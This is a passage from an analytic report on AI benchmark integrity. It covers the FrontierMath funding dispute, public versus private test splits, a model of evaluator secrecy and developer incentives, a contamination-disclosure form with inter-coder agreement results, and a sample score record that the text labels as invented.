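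There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But outsiders couldn't check, and at first neither could Epoch AI. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, he also said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set, which was still unfinished. Besiroglu had called this set "unseen" by OpenAI, although under the published terms OpenAI would see the problems.

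A holdout of 50 problems can detect only a large leak. If o3 had solved 25% of the other 250 problems, the gap would have been significant at the usual 5% level only with 6 or fewer of the 50 solved.

Epoch AI now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. When the corrected version came out, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 was in the lead. OpenAI's access evidently didn't guarantee it first place, but leakage could still have raised its scores. Epoch AI could look for leakage by checking whether OpenAI's models reproduced the old answer key's wrong answers more often than other models did.

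Some of Epoch AI's newer tests avoid the problem. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems, written in Lean, that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. There was no answer key for a sponsor to see, and anyone with a proof can check it. People still have to judge whether each Lean version states the original problem correctly.

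Other hosts have conflicts of interest too. Scale AI ranks models on secret tests in its SEAL leaderboards, and it also sells training data to model developers. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the data it sells may resemble its tests, which could help its clients even if no test question leaks. They contrast this with NIST's tests of face recognition software. NIST often keeps the test images secret even after a test, but it has no commercial stake in the result, accepts any vendor and publishes detailed error analyses.

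### Splitting a benchmark into public and private parts

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private but publishing its design, meaning a description of the ability the test measures and evidence that it measures that ability. Their example is the SAT, an American college admissions test, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes studies of how well scores predict college grades. Few AI benchmarks have such evidence.

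Their definition of content also includes the rules for scoring answers and combining the scores, which seems a mistake. Publishing these rules reveals none of the answers and makes it easier to find scoring bugs like the one in LM Evaluation Harness.

#### What secrecy does to incentives

Some of the same researchers have also modelled how secrecy affects developers. In Truong, Wang and colleagues' *Strategic Evaluation*, each task *f* has a weight μ(*f*) for how much it matters to society, and the value of a model θ is its weighted average score:

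u(θ) = Σ μ(f) · f(θ).

The evaluator knows only some of these tasks. If it publishes a fixed set, the developer trains for that set and has no reason to improve at anything else. If the evaluator instead scores one task picked at random from a secret set, the developer does best by training for everything it thinks might come up. Compared with the best possible model, society then loses at most

4B · TV(μ, π).

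Here π is the developer's belief about what the test contains, and B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and π.

Suppose mathematics and medicine matter equally, but the developer expects 60% of the test to be mathematics. TV is then 0.1, and the loss is at most 0.4B, or 40 points if scores can range from 0 to 100. If the developer expects 75% mathematics, the limit rises to B, which guarantees nothing because no model can fall short of the best one by more than B. The result therefore helps only if the developer already has a fairly accurate idea of how much each subject matters.

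A score based on one task is also very noisy. Using *k* tasks divides the variance by about *k*, but the developer sees those tasks afterwards and gradually learns what the evaluator tends to test. The proposed remedy is for the evaluator to keep looking for neglected tasks, for example in users' complaints, and add them faster than the developer can adapt.

The researchers simulated this with tasks based on the results of 48 models on MMLU-Pro. The evaluator knew only tasks that used four of eight underlying skills. When it published its tasks, the simulated developer neglected the other four skills. When it kept them secret, a developer who knew of all eight came close to the best possible model. Over 200 rounds, the advantage of secrecy faded if the evaluator never changed its mix of tasks, and recovered if it did. The simulation agrees with the mathematics, but it assumes that developers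 behave as the theory says. Real evaluators may also change their tasks too slowly. According to Truong and colleagues, Stanford's HELM suite added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

Hiding what a test covers makes its scores harder to interpret, and researchers acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce accountability. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Design* suggests publishing a description of the ability being tested and one or more practice tests, while keeping the real test secret. Developers can train on the practice tests, and the evaluator checks whether a model's score on the secret test is as high as its practice score predicts. The chapter calls this "an aspirational design rather than a closed theory".

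#### What public and private scores have shown

Several benchmarks already have such a split. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, has a public part, a secret part that determines the ranking, and a reserve of 672 questions to replace the secret part if it leaks. All 13 models scored on the secret part within 0.07 points of their full-benchmark result. *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, measured the abilities of 47 model configurations on its public and private parts, and the two sets of results had a correlation of about 0.97. No model stood out as doing much better on the public part.

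On *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of tool use with 500 public and 500 private tasks, most models did better on the public half. The average gap was 8.4 percentage points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.8 points lower on the public half.

A higher score on the public half of MCP-Atlas than on the private half could be a sign of leakage, but *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists two other reasons for such a gap. Developers may have trained for that type of task without seeing the questions, or the private part may test a different mix of skills. The public half may also be easier. For a model that solves 60% of the tasks, chance alone gives the gap a standard deviation of about 3 points. *MCP-Atlas* sensibly treats the gaps as a reason to investigate, not as proof of leakage.

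A split into public and private parts works best if the author assigns questions at random, makes both parts large, and keeps the private part away from developers. Models that finished training before the public part came out can then serve as a baseline. If they score 4 points higher on the public part than on the private part, and a newer model scores 10 points higher, the extra 6 points need an explanation.

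### A disclosure form and an audit

Even with a secret test, an evaluator can say how it produced a score. Angulo and colleagues propose a form with four fields:

- **Strata:** scores for subgroups of the test, with the size of each.
- **Elicitation:** the software and its version, the computing budget, the number of attempts and how the evaluator combined them.
- **Contamination controls:** for each of the five types of leakage, whether the evaluator controlled it. "Unknown" is a valid entry, with a reason.
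- **Regeneration:** whether others can generate fresh questions by the same procedure.

The form makes omissions obvious, but it can't expose a false entry. The form is also easy to fill in too generously. One published example lists acquired leakage as controlled because the network was off and somebody had read the transcripts. The form's checking program flags this entry, which should be "unknown" under the form's rules because nobody monitored the boundary of the test environment.

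To see what evaluators already disclose, two outside coders examined 41 documents, including system cards and benchmark papers. The final figures cover 38 of them. The figures for acquired leakage cover only 21, because this kind of leakage can't occur when a model has no access to anything outside its weights.

| Information | Fully reported | At least mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Strata | 39% | 58% |
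| Elicitation | 13% | 92% |
| Direct leakage | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative leakage | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal leakage | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional leakage | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired leakage | 5% | 38% |
| Regeneration | 11% | 50% |

The coders agreed poorly. The usual measure is kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Across the eight rows, a version that gives partial credit for near misses ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. One coder who repeated five documents reached 0.84 with their own earlier answers.

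Some of these values understate how well the coders agreed. On derivative leakage, they gave the same code 79% of the time, but kappa was 0.00 because nearly every code was "absent", so chance would produce about as much agreement. On strata and acquired leakage, agreement was also low on a measure that accounts for this kind of imbalance. The coders had to pick the first capability score in each document, and they named the same benchmark in only 25 of 35 documents, so they were sometimes describing different tests.

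The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, especially the 13% for elicitation, which depends on a disputed rule about what counts as identifying the software. But it is fairly safe to say that few documents give enough detail about leakage. None fully addressed all five types.

### A record for a hidden-answer score

For a secret test, the form also needs details such as the test version, the model's identity, the number of submissions and the host's interests. The record below includes these details for an invented test, with invented models and results. The questions are public, and the answer key is on the author's server.

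| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | Version of 1 October 2026, 500 questions. The author has published a hash of the question file and a salted hash of the key. |
| Models | A and B, both open-weight. The record gives the hash of each weight file. |
| Evaluator and host | A university laboratory ran the models. Neither it nor the test's author has received money from either developer. |
| Prompt and scoring | Server template 3, no solved examples. The scoring code is public. |
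| Settings | Temperature 0.6, at most 32,000 tokens per answer, no tools. The record names the software version and the chip. |
| Attempts | Five runs per model. The laboratory submitted all ten and none before them. Scores are averages. |
| Result | A 82.4%, B 78.2%. Standard deviation between runs: 1.2 points for each model. |
| Strata | Physical sciences (250 questions): A 80.0%, B 78.0%. Life sciences (250): A 84.8%, B 78.4%. Margin of error about 5 points each. |
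| Direct leakage | Controlled. Both models' weights were public before the questions were. |
| Derivative leakage | Not controlled. The author wrote the questions from textbooks. |
| Temporal leakage | Not applicable. The answers were settled long ago. |
| Distributional leakage | Unknown, not assessed. There is no reworded version. |
| Acquired leakage | Not applicable. The models had no tools or network access. |
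| Regeneration | None. The laboratory keeps all outputs, and the server can rescore them if the key changes. |

Another evaluator could download the same weights, check the hashes, and repeat the five runs for each model. With this much variation between runs, each model's new average should usually be within 1.5 points of the old one, and A's lead should be within about 2 points of the original 4.2. If either result differs by much more than that, the evaluators should first compare their settings and then ask the host to rescore the original outputs.
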